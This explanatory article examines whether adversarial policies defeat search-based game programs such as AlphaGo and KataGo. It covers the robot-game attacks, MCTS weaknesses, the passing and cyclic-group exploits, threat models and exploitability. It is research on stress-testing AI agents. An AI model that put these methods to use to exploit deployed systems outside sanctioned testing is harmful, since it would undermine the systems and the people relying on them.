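# Do adversarial policies still work against game-playing systems that search ahead, such as AlphaGo?

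## What adversarial policies are and why AlphaGo raised a question

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes, usually by giving each available action a probability. An adversarial policy is one trained to defeat a particular AI agent using only legal moves. The attacker does not alter the agent's software or feed it false data. An adversarial policy need not play well in general, and it may lose to almost any other opponent. Researchers call the attacking agent the adversary and the fixed agent it trains against the victim.

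The first adversarial policies, in 2019, beat neural networks that controlled simulated robots and acted without looking ahead. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, instead examines thousands of possible futures before each move, using a planning method called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). A trick that fools a network for a single step might fail against a program that searches this way.

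The games discussed here are two-player and zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Such a game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can do better by changing only their own. No opponent, however it is trained, can do better on average against an equilibrium strategy than it would if both sides played perfectly. Computing an equilibrium is infeasible for large games, so developers approximate one by self-play, in which an agent plays copies or earlier versions of itself and training makes the winning choices more likely. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but the forms used in practice have no such guarantee. Even so, an agent trained entirely against opponents that were trying to beat it seems a poor target for an attack.

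### The first experiments

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested that expectation. As victims, they used agents that a team at OpenAI had trained by self-play and released to the public. Each agent controls a simulated robot with a human-like or four-legged body in a game against another robot. It observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo, a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen.

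The method depends on freezing the victim. Let *s* be the state of the game, *a* the adversary's action, *v* the victim's action, and T(*s*, *a*, *v*) the probabilities of the next state. If the victim's policy π never changes, its action is only one more random ingredient in the environment, and the adversary faces the dynamics

T′(*s*, *a*) = T(*s*, *a*, *v*), with *v* drawn from π(· | *s*).

The two-player game has become a one-player problem that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can tackle directly. The adversary maximises its expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted more. It receives a reward only at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. It can play against the victim as often as it likes but has no access to the victim's network weights. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of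 the 680 to 1,360 million used to train the victims. One run took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In their slides on the work, Gleave and colleagues set the adversary beside an ordinary opponent from self-play, each facing the same kind of victim:

| Game | Task of the victim's opponent | Ordinary opponent wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Stop the runner | 47% | 86% |
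| Kick and Defend | Stop the kicker from scoring | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | Outlast the other wrestler | 71% | 63% |

In the first two games, the adversary never stands up. It drops to the ground and contorts its limbs, and without being touched, the runner or kicker loses its balance or fails to kick. This approach fails in sumo, where a wrestler that falls first loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack worked poorly with four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions to manipulate (15 dimensions instead of 24), though four-legged robots are also harder to knock off balance.

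Unfamiliarity with the adversary does not by itself explain why the victims lose in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. The team also tested an opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp, and both won less than 1% of the time in those games. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50%, so a fair part of the adversary's 93% win rate in that game comes from a kicker that often misses anyway.

In a second, more telling test, the team blindfolded the victim, the runner in You Shall Not Pass, by replacing the opponent's position in its input with a fixed, typical starting value. This helped an ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. But against the adversary, the blindfolded runner won 99% of its games, whereas the runner that could see had lost 86%. The adversary had therefore been winning entirely through its posture's effect on the victim's network, not by physically blocking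 the runner. Recordings of the network's internal activity fit this account, since the adversary pushed that activity further from its usual range than an opponent flailing at random did.

These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats the seeing victim, the blindfolded victim beats the adversary, and the seeing victim is better than the blindfolded one against normal opposition. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, found this surprising because the real sports are close to transitive, with professional footballers and wrestlers reliably beating amateurs. Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that learns to beat its current opponent also becomes stronger against all the others. Where that assumption fails, training can settle into a local equilibrium, in which each agent is well adapted to the partner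 it trained with and neither tries the behaviour that would reveal the other's weaknesses. A further experiment supports this explanation, because an ordinary self-play opponent did not improve when trained further against the frozen victim, while training from a random starting point found the weakness.

The obvious fix is to train the victim against its adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut that adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues ran the same attack on the retrained victim, they obtained a new adversary that won at least as often as the first. The new adversary played differently, lying on the ground to trip the runner.

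### The question about AlphaGo

It was unclear how far this result applied to the best game-playing systems. The victims were the state of the art for their games in 2019, but they were much weaker than human athletes. They also chose actions directly from their observations, in some cases with a memory of earlier moments, without simulating what would happen next. The setting favoured the attacker too. A two-legged robot is always close to falling, so a small error in its movements can lose the game, whereas a board game offers a limited set of distinct moves, and a move has to be seriously bad to have the same effect.

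Early discussion did not address these differences. In 2019 Gleave and colleagues cited AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, only as an example of what self-play can achieve. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) linked the finding to the technique behind AlphaZero, although nobody had attacked AlphaZero itself. The link is accurate for the training method but does not account for AlphaZero's search.

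Gleave discussed the question in a December 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2020). He said that one limitation of the team's work was that they had not attacked any system like AlphaGo, and that whether anyone could was an open question. He suspected that even a very strong neural network would still be vulnerable when playing without search. He expected tree search to make an attack much harder, because the adversary would have to fool the system "even once it can see the consequences of taking a stupid action". Filan was less sure that search would be a sufficient defence, and gave the example of a non-expert Go player whose opponent plays something close to a standard opening that needs a different reply. The familiar reply looks fine, and the damage shows only several moves later, beyond what the player can read out. Gleave thought this was a good comparison. It illustrates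 the main worry about lookahead as a defence, which is that search helps only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the consequences.

In the lecture *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Gleave (2023) proposed two hypotheses about vulnerability to adversarial policies. The first was that it might disappear once a system is far stronger than any human. The second was that it is a fault of fast, intuitive judgement, which deliberate thinking ahead would correct. Go programs are well suited to testing both because they are superhuman and search ahead, and an experimenter can turn the search off or increase it without changing the network.

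### The Go needed to follow the experiments

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Black goes first. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured. The empty points directly next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board.

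Most games depend on which groups can permanently avoid capture. A group that encloses two separate empty points is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it and cannot legally or usefully fill either one first. A group is dead if its owner cannot prevent its capture against correct play. The status of many groups is not yet settled. A surrounded group without two such points may still survive by capturing some of the stones around it, and the outcome then depends on which side runs out of liberties first. A player who miscounts liberties or wrongly believes a group is alive can therefore lose a very large group all at once.

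A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side counts its stones on the board plus the empty points that only its own stones surround. Human players first agree which remaining stones are dead and remove them. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, common in computer Go, there is no such agreement, and every stone still on the board counts as alive. One hopeless black stone inside a large white territory then prevents White from counting the empty points there, unless White captures it before passing.

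White receives a fixed number of extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second. Komi is commonly 7.5 under area scoring, and the half point prevents draws. When the players are unequal in strength, the weaker one plays Black and starts with two or more handicap stones on the board. In some positions, the players could capture a single stone back and forth forever. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, and the broader superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

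Go has simple rules but an enormous number of possible games. A typical game lasts around 150 moves, with around 250 choices at each. From these figures, Dean (2026) calculates in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the full tree of continuations has roughly 10³⁶⁰ nodes. A program can search only a tiny fraction of this tree, so it needs a way to choose which part to search.

### From AlphaGo to KataGo

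One of AlphaGo's neural networks, the policy, learned from about 30 million moves by strong human players to predict their next move. DeepMind then improved a copy of it through self-play. Without any search, the human-imitating version won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older open-source program that did search, and the self-play version won 85%. A second network, the value network, learned to estimate the chance of winning from a position by predicting the results of 30 million further self-play games. Go programs had used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) since the 2000s. According to Dean, AlphaGo added the learned networks to it, so that the imitation policy guided which moves the search examined and the value network scored the positions they led to. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one, and in 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by three to nil.

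AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned from self-play alone, without human games. It also merged the two networks into one with two outputs, a design that later programs kept. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates who will win. AlphaZero used the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. During training, the program repeatedly plays itself using search, and the policy head learns to imitate the moves the search selected while the value head learns to predict the winner.

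KataGo, which the programmer David Wu introduced in 2019, follows AlphaZero's method but needs far less computing. It has extra outputs that serve only to speed up learning, such as a forecast of which side will end up owning each point. It also takes some hand-made inputs about tactical situations. After the equivalent of 513 days on a single data-centre graphics processor, it was beating ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. Later KataGo networks have had more than 15,000 such days of training.

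Much of that strength depends on search. Search is usually measured in visits, the number of positions it adds per move; a program that plays straight from its policy head uses one visit. In a 2023 lecture, Gleave placed KataGo on the Elo scale of human professionals, where a lead of 400 Elo points means winning about nine games in ten. Without search, KataGo was rated 2500, about the same as the world's 860th-ranked player. With 64 visits it reached 3563, around the world's top 20, and with 1,024 visits it reached 4629, some 800 Elo points above Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked human. Shin beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, but with two handicap stones, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values that handicap at about 17 points on the board. Shin planned to avoid fights and hold on to the lead, which is sound Go strategy and not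 an adversarial policy.

KataGo and AlphaGo are harder to compare because they have never played each other. In the conference talk on their attack, Wang and colleagues estimated that AlphaZero would beat the 2016 AlphaGo 99.97% of the time and that KataGo would beat AlphaZero 98% of the time. The first figure comes from a published rating gap of 1,446 points, which is actually for AlphaGo Zero rather than AlphaZero, and the second from a gap of about 700. Together, these gaps put KataGo over 2,000 points ahead of AlphaGo, while Gleave's lecture gave the lead as about 1,000. Adding rating gaps from different pools of players is unreliable, so the size of KataGo's lead is uncertain, although the order of the programs is not in much doubt.

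DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017 and never released its networks. Outside researchers therefore can't use it as a victim, since an adversary needs to play a very large number of games against a copy. KataGo is open source, and anyone can download it along with networks from every stage of its training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) write that they also chose KataGo because they expected the strongest public Go program to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems are vulnerable too. Any conclusion about AlphaGo has to be inferred from systems like KataGo, which also combine a network with tree search but were not trained on human games.

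## How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move, and whether it should protect

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and KataGo choose their moves with nearly the same search. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) treats the DeepMind programs as variants of one algorithm, and Wang and colleagues describe KataGo's search the same way, except for one detail of how it handles untried moves. Any weakness in the search itself would therefore apply to AlphaGo too, although outside researchers cannot test AlphaGo.

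### One search, step by step

The search builds a tree of positions. The root is the position now on the board, and below each position are the positions one legal move away. The tree starts with the root alone and grows by one position at a time:

1. Starting at the root, the program picks a move by a fixed rule, goes to the resulting position, and repeats this until it comes to a position that the tree does not yet contain.
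2. It adds that position to the tree.
3. The network's value head and policy head evaluate the new position. If the game has ended there, the actual result replaces the value head's estimate.
4. The program carries the value back up the path to the root. Every position on the path gains one visit, and its mean value becomes the average of all the evaluations made at or below it.

When the program has used up its visits, it plays the most-visited move at the root. During training it instead picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, which gives more varied games. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs, which evaluated a new position by playing random moves from it to the end of the game.

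Almost everything depends on the rule in the first step. For each move *c* available in a position, the program computes

score(*c*) = V(*c*) + α · P(*c*) · √N / (1 + n(*c*))

and follows the move with the highest score. V(*c*) is the mean value found so far below that move. P(*c*) is the move's prior, the probability that the policy head gave it before any search. N is the number of visits that have already passed through the position to one of its moves, n(*c*) is the number that went to this particular move, and α is a constant set by the programmer.

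V(*c*) draws the search towards moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is a bonus that is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and shrinks each time the search tries the move. Because √N keeps growing, a move's bonus grows while the search ignores it, so the search eventually visits any move with a prior above zero, though how soon depends on the prior.

An untried move has no mean value yet. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source Go program, provisionally give it the mean value of the current position, minus a penalty that grows with the combined prior of the moves already tried. Once the search has tried the moves the policy head favours, every other move therefore starts below that mean. AlphaGo does not assign provisional values this way.

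At positions where the opponent is to move, the program subtracts the bonus instead of adding it and follows the move with the lowest score, because what is good for the opponent is bad for the program. The priors still come from the program's own policy head, so the search explores replies to which that policy head gives a high probability, and it may give very few visits to the moves of an opponent with an unusual plan. An adversary can avoid the same problem in its own search by using the victim's network to predict the victim's moves.

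### Why search looks like a defence

An adversarial policy wins by leading its victim into a blunder. In a board game, a blunder's consequences follow through legal moves, so they lie somewhere below it in the game tree. If the search reaches them, the blunder's mean value falls, the search visits other moves more often, and the program plays something better. For this reason, Gleave expected in 2020 that tree search would make attacks much harder. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued similarly that MCTS differs from the fixed policy attacked in an earlier paper because it is "supposed to be complete in the limit" and improves on the network's policy during the game.

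The claim about the limit has been proved, at least for UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), the standard form of MCTS before AlphaGo. UCT has no prior, and its bonus is a constant times √(log N / n(*c*)), which also grows while the search ignores a move. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) explains that the search therefore visits every position infinitely often if it runs forever, and that the share of visits to inferior moves shrinks towards zero.

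*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, by AlphaZero's developers (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), makes the more practical argument that MCTS averages over a neural network's occasional errors, which "tend to cancel out" across a large subtree. A conventional chess engine assumes the best reply at every level, so a single badly wrong estimate can reach the root. The paper also reports that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than the chess engine Stockfish and the shogi engine Elmo did, which would be odd if search were mostly compounding the network's mistakes.

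In Go, a search that looks far enough ahead can find the consequences of a blunder, because the game ends with a score determined by the rules and a group that cannot survive eventually comes off the board. But the capture may be dozens of moves away. Until the search reaches it, the value head's estimate is the only sign of trouble, and if that estimate is wrong about the group, the positions leading up to the capture look fine too.

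Averaging many evaluations reduces error when some estimates are too high and others too low. It does not help when the network makes the same mistake in every position of the subtree, which is likely if all those positions contain the feature that causes the mistake. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero rotated or reflected the board at random before each evaluation so that the average would cover different biases, but this does not correct a misjudgement that is the same in all eight orientations. In the LessWrong discussion, KataGo's author David Wu describes an error of this kind. The network consistently misjudges positions with a large cyclic group, a connected chain of stones that closes into a ring around other stones, and the misjudgement disappears if one edits the position to break the ring. The ring stays on the board through most continuations, so thousands of evaluations can all be wrong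 in the same way. Averaging is then a disadvantage, because the few visits that do reach the capture carry little weight against the thousands that stopped before it.

How much influence the policy head retains is something that Grill and colleagues worked out exactly. They showed that the shares of visits produced by AlphaZero's rule closely follow the solution of an optimisation problem. Let *y* be a way of dividing the visits among the moves. The search approximates the *y* that maximises

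Σ *y*(*c*) · V(*c*) − λ · KL(P, *y*), with λ = α · √N / (M + N),

where M is the number of legal moves and KL(P, *y*), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far *y* departs from the prior. The search is thus a compromise between the values it has found and the policy head's initial opinion. The weight λ falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits, so a hundredfold increase in search makes the prior count for about a tenth as much. This supports the optimistic view in the long run, as the prior's direct pull does fade. It fades slowly, though, and the values that replace it come from the same network.

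### An illustration with two moves

In this invented example, α is 1 and values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Move A looks natural, with a prior of 0.97 and a mean value of 0.98, but it loses a large group. Move B saves the group, but its prior is only 0.01 and its value from the network is 0.90. The search has not yet found the refutation of A, so these values do not change.

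Each visit to a move lowers its bonus, so over a long search the scores of the two moves level out, a tendency that *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) also observes in practice. Setting the scores equal gives the division of visits:

0.98 + 0.97 · √N / (1 + n(A)) = 0.90 + 0.01 · √N / (1 + n(B)).

B gets about 10 visits out of 10,000 and about 120 out of a million. To a good approximation, B's visit count is α times its prior times √N, divided by the gap in value between the moves. Making B's prior ten times higher would therefore give it about as many visits as searching a hundred times more.

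A hundred visits may be enough to show that B works if the follow-up is obvious. But suppose B saves the group only if the program finds a second quiet move after the opponent's reply, with the same low prior of 0.01 and the same gap of 0.08 below the natural alternative. The search first tries such a move after about 214 visits to the position. In a search of a million visits, the position after B has only about 120, so the search never tries the second move. The table extends the calculation, assuming the opponent has a single sensible reply each time.

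| Quiet moves needed in a row | Visits at the root before the search first tries the last of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 200 |
| 2 | about 3 million |
| 3 | about 600 trillion |

Each further move roughly squares the requirement and multiplies it by 64, so more computing power barely helps. A slightly better network, however, could eliminate the problem.

The program can also avoid A by finding out that it loses, which is how search corrects most of the policy head's mistakes. If the value head gives low estimates for positions two or three moves after A, A's mean value falls early and B soon takes over. Late detection is a problem because the earlier favourable estimates remain in the average. Suppose the search finds the refutation after 10,000 visits, and every later visit to A returns a certain loss. It takes around 890 of these visits to pull A's mean down to 0.90, and B then needs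 more than 10,000 further visits to overtake A's total. A program that stopped at 15,000 visits would play A even though its tree already contained the refutation. Grill and colleagues list this lag among the drawbacks of choosing by visit count, and some programs reduce it by also considering a move's value in the final choice.

Training can make the neglect worse. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero's searches during training used 800 rounds per move, so B would receive one or two visits, or about 0.2% of the total. The policy head learns to imitate the visit shares, so the next version of the network would tend to give B a prior even lower than 0.01. According to Grill and colleagues, training also cannot improve the probability of a move that the search never samples. AlphaZero's developers countered this by adding random noise to the priors at the root during training, so the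 program occasionally tries unlikely moves. The noise applies only to the first move of each search, so it helps much less with finding a plan that needs two or three unlikely moves in a row.

### How slow convergence can be

The squaring in the table is the core of a theoretical result that predates AlphaGo. Coquelin and Munos designed a decision problem to mislead UCT. It works like a corridor with D junctions, where the player can either leave with a reward or continue at each junction. Leaving at the first junction gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, leaving at the second gives 1 − 2/D, and so on down to 0 at the last. Going all the way through gives the best reward, 1. Each step toward it looks worse than the one before until the end, so the search spends nearly all its visits on the early exits. UCT eventually finds the best reward, but the number of attempts it needs grows faster than any ordinary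 exponential in D.

The 2007 proofs contained an oversight about how large the rewards may be. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected it and extended the argument to the selection rule in AlphaGo and its successors. For the search to go one step further down the corridor, they show, the number of visits at a junction must be at least the square of the number at the next junction, divided by (*c*D)², where *c* is α times the prior. Repeating this from the end of the corridor back to its start gives a minimum of

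2^(2^*k*) visits, where *k* is D − 1 − 2 log₂(*c*D), rounded down.

With 20 junctions and *c* = 2, the formula gives 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ visits. (The paper prints 2²⁰⁴⁸, which does not follow from its formula.) Checking every path in a tree of that depth, with two moves per position, would take about a million steps. So exhaustive search can quickly solve some problems that AlphaGo's search would, in practice, never solve.

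The proof assumes that the policy head gives each of the two moves a prior of one half. The search would be much faster if the prior favoured going on, and even slower if it favoured leaving, as in the two-move illustration. The proof also assumes that the search keeps revisiting exits whose value it already knows, so the bound would not hold for a program that never revisited a finished position. Orseau and Munos therefore suggest imagining a tree that never ends. This assumption is not very restrictive in Go, where the tree below almost any midgame move is too large to exhaust.

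It is less clear whether anything like the corridor occurs in a two-player game. Coquelin and Munos thought the extension to two players was straightforward. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, object that a player with a winning strategy must have an answer to every reply, so a won game contains an enormous number of winning endings, not a single one hidden among exponentially many bad ones. This objection is fair for the tree as a whole, but it is weaker for a local fight in which each side has only one reasonable reply at a time, because such a sequence is close to a corridor.

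Even a short corridor can cause problems. In simulations of the same kind of tree, *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) found that UCT began choosing the deceptive early exits at a depth of 10.

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that worst-case bounds cannot explain why UCT succeeded in Go with the limited number of visits available in a real game. Presumably most Go positions are much easier than the worst case, and a trained network makes them easier still. But an adversary's training rewards it for reaching whichever positions the victim handles badly, so the rarity of such positions in normal games offers only weak reassurance. The bounds do not show whether the adversary can steer the game towards them.

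### Traps close to the surface

In the corridor, a search fails if it doesn't look deep enough in the right place, but tree search can also miss a danger only a few moves away. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) call a position a level-*k* trap if a player has just moved into it and the opponent can now force a win in *k* moves. They looked for these traps in 200 grandmaster chess games and 200 partly random ones. After 47 half-moves, the player could move into a trap of level 5 or less in about 12% of the grandmaster positions.

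They then gave UCT as much search as a conventional engine would need to prove that the trap loses. UCT's values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so the trap move should have scored close to −1. With a level-1 trap, UCT scored the trap move −0.250 and its preferred move −0.083, a clear difference. With a level-5 trap, the scores were −0.066 and −0.056, close enough that UCT could easily have chosen the losing move.

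More search did not help much. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT inside the trap, so that every visit went to the losing position, and allowed it ten times as many visits as the conventional engine needed. It recognised the level-3 trap, but its estimates for the level-5 and level-7 traps stayed above −0.15, although a few runs eventually solved the level-7 one. In the level-7 position, the problem was that UCT spent nearly 95% of its time on continuations more than seven moves deep, following lines that looked promising, and hardly examined the line that contained the refutation.

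Ramanujan and colleagues thought that such traps were highly unlikely in Go, and used this to explain why UCT did better there than in chess. A chess game can end suddenly with the loss of one piece, the king, whereas a Go game depends on territory built up over the whole board. Their view is reasonable for typical games, but the capture of a very large group can decide a Go game as abruptly as checkmate, and an adversary would look for that kind of event.

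UCT in 2010 had no policy head to guide it and no value head to detect danger early, so these numbers do not carry over to AlphaZero. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish in chess, where traps are common. A good network evidently compensates for most of what the search would miss. The protection is therefore only as good as the network in the position at hand, and an adversary has a reason to seek positions where the network is poor.

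### When more search makes play worse

In the cases so far, extra search has helped slowly or not at all, but it hasn't made play worse. In the early 1980s, researchers studying conventional game search found artificial games in which looking further ahead led to worse decisions, an effect known as lookahead pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether this could also happen in MCTS.

They generated artificial two-player games in which every position is a win for one side. When the player to move is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, called the critical rate. No move is a mistake if γ = 0, and only one move is correct if γ = 1. In their sample of chess positions, between 40% and 50% had an estimated critical rate above 0.9.

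Their theorem covers UCT in games with γ = 1. If the exploration constant is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for a budget of N positions, UCT gets worse as it searches more, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. A constant that large makes the search spread its visits evenly instead of concentrating on good moves. Deep in the tree, the proportion of won positions is almost the same below a winning move as below a losing one, so the two moves' averages become indistinguishable. For a budget of 10,000 positions, the constant would have to exceed 200,000, which is far larger than a game programmer would use, so the theorem alone is not a reason for concern.

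The experiments are more relevant because the effect appeared at ordinary settings. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of conditions and had UCT search between 10 and 100,000 positions, with imperfect evaluations modelled on Stockfish's. At γ = 1, more search led to worse decisions regardless of the exploration constant, the number of moves per position or the type of evaluation. At γ = 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a lot of exploration, and at γ = 0.5 it almost vanished. The search again had no policy head, and the theorem depends on spreading visits evenly, whereas programs like KataGo concentrate them strongly. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the effect arises in real games.

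Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, provide some evidence from real Go. They tested KataGo on endgame puzzles, using a solver that computes perfect play by splitting the board into independent regions. In the 22 original puzzles, which come from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames, White can win by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's strong network found a winning move 58.2% of the time without search and 73.6% of the time when searching with 100 visits. They then doubled the visits ten times, up to 102,400. A weak network mostly kept improving, but reached only about 60% on the hard puzzles. The strong network improved at first and then got worse.

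In one puzzle, KataGo switched to a winning move at around 1,600 visits, but with deeper search that move's value dropped again and KataGo settled on a losing one. Its estimated chance of winning stayed high for the losing moves throughout, so the estimates did not distinguish them from winning moves, and additional visits only changed which move was ahead. In another puzzle, the only winning move rose and then fell back, and after 25,600 visits almost all further search went to a losing move.

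With only 22 puzzles, one different answer changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, so part of the decline could be chance. The errors were also small by the standards of an adversarial attack. Losing a single point turns White's half-point win into a defeat, and KataGo often went wrong by preferring a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. In easier endgames, KataGo with 100 visits chose correctly over 98% of the time. Still, the failures are consistent with the theory. A little search helped a lot when the network could distinguish good moves from bad ones, but a thousand times more search did not reliably make up for the network's inability to do so.

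## What counts as a successful attack and as transfer

Theory doesn't settle whether an opponent can steer a program like KataGo into the positions that its search handles badly, so this has to be tested in games. How much a win proves depends on what the attacker could do and what resources the attack required.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. Wang and colleagues kept the threat model from the robot experiments, in which the attacker can make only legal moves and the victim's weights stay fixed, and added gray-box access. A gray-box attacker can run the victim's network on any position but can't see its weights. A white-box attacker can also see the weights, while a black-box attacker can only watch the victim's moves.

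The restriction to legal moves rules out some easier attacks. Lan and colleagues (2022) made KataGo play badly, when it searched with fewer than 50 visits, by adding two moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that the network's input also includes the recent moves, so the altered input implies that KataGo itself had just chosen a poor one. That would give the attacker control over the victim's moves, and an attacker with that control could win by making the victim resign.

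Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on the scoring rules. The first adversary trained against KataGo won by getting it to pass too early, while stray enemy stones still kept its territory from counting under the Tromp-Taylor rules. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, report that some Go players doubted this was a "real" exploit, because humans would have removed those stones and given KataGo the win. They reply that KataGo has no inherent notion of how humans play, so its safety under human rules is largely luck. The reply is fair, since KataGo trained mostly under the computer rules, but a win of this kind reveals little about how well the program judges a fight.

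### Winning without playing better

An adversary can have a high win rate without having found a flaw in the victim. KataGo with another year of training would beat the current version simply by playing better Go. To rule out this explanation, Wang and colleagues check whether some third player loses to the victim but beats the adversary, the same non-transitivity seen in the robot games.

One of the team, a Go novice, served as the third player and beat both of their main adversaries with either colour. The team also put the stronger adversary on KGS, a public Go server, for a month. It played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. This rank may understate its ability, because it chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies even when it played people. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much. Such a model would have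 had to improve its play enormously for it to beat KataGo by ordinary means.

Games between programs also suggest that the passing adversary was not simply getting better at Go. As it trained against the 2022 KataGo network, its win rate against an older, weaker network fell to around 22%.

An attack is more surprising if it took little computing to train, because self-play should already have exposed any weakness that is easy to find. Every Go program has weaknesses, since perfect play is out of reach, and with unlimited computing someone could presumably find them. The passing adversary took about 20 days of computing on one data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of what Wang and colleagues estimate for KataGo. Their later adversary, which attacks cyclic groups, took 2,223 days, or 14%. It needed less than 2% as many training games as KataGo, but the games took a lot of computing because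 the victim searched deeply in many of them.

These percentages depend on how training compute is counted. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the 14% to 10%. They also attacked a small Go network of their own with an adversary that took 467% as much compute to train as its victim, including the training of the older adversary it started from, or about 73% counting only the additional training. Whether that attack took little compute depends on whether the attacker already had the older adversary.

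The adversary could also gain an unfair advantage by searching more than the victim during the game. This is not a concern when the victim uses thousands or millions of visits, because the adversary uses only 600. In some of Tseng and colleagues' tests the victim had just 512, so they reduced the adversaries' search. Three of their adversaries still won between 13% and 29% of games without any search.

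### Exploitability

Game theory has a measure of how badly a fixed program can lose. Let u(σ, π) be the average result of an opponent σ against the program π, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and let *v* be the opponent's average result if both sides played perfectly. The program's exploitability is

E(π) = max u(σ, π) − *v*, taking the maximum over every possible opponent σ.

If the players take each colour equally often, *v* is 0, because any advantage of one colour cancels out. An adversary that wins 97% of such games averages 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so the program's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. A better adversary may exist, so the exploitability may be higher, and a failed attack does not show that a program is safe.

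Calculating exploitability exactly can require searching the whole game tree. Researchers have managed this for a form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, but Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues tested how close a trained opponent comes to the best possible one in cases where they knew the best possible result. Against players that moved at random, the trained opponent usually achieved at least 95% of the maximum, though only 90% in limit Texas hold'em. Nobody can measure how far a trained opponent falls short of the maximum against a strong Go program.

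A lower bound can also depend heavily on the method of attack. Timbers and colleagues cite an older poker technique whose result against one fixed strategy ranged from a loss of 867 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a gain of 46, depending on which bets the attacker considered. The gain proves that the strategy has a weakness, though the loss alone would have suggested it was sound.

However, a much stronger Go player would also establish a high lower bound on exploitability, so the test for non-transitivity is still needed to distinguish a trick from superior play.

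### Four meanings of transfer

An attack transfers if it works in a setting other than the one in which the adversary trained, without further training. Researchers call it zero-shot transfer when the victim is a system the adversary has never trained against. Discussions of AlphaGo tend to mix four kinds of change, each of which needs its own experiment:

| What changes | Experiment that would settle it |
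|---|---|
| The victim begins to search | Train an adversary against a network without search, then test it against the same network with 2, 4, 8 and more visits |
| The victim searches far more than in training | Stop training at a fixed number of visits, then test at many times that number |
| The victim is a different network or program | Test the unchanged adversary against a strong program it has never met |
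| A person replaces the adversary | Have someone study the adversary's games, then beat the program without computer help |

When an adversary starts losing to a victim that has search switched on, the victim may still be unable to see the danger. If the adversary predicts the victim's moves as though the victim had no search, more search makes those predictions less accurate. Wang and colleagues add that a victim with more search may enter fewer dangerous positions without recognizing the danger. To separate these explanations, they took positions in which the victim had made a losing move and gave it more search in the same position. An attacker can also train a new adversary against the searching victim, so an old adversary's failure leaves open whether search protects the program.

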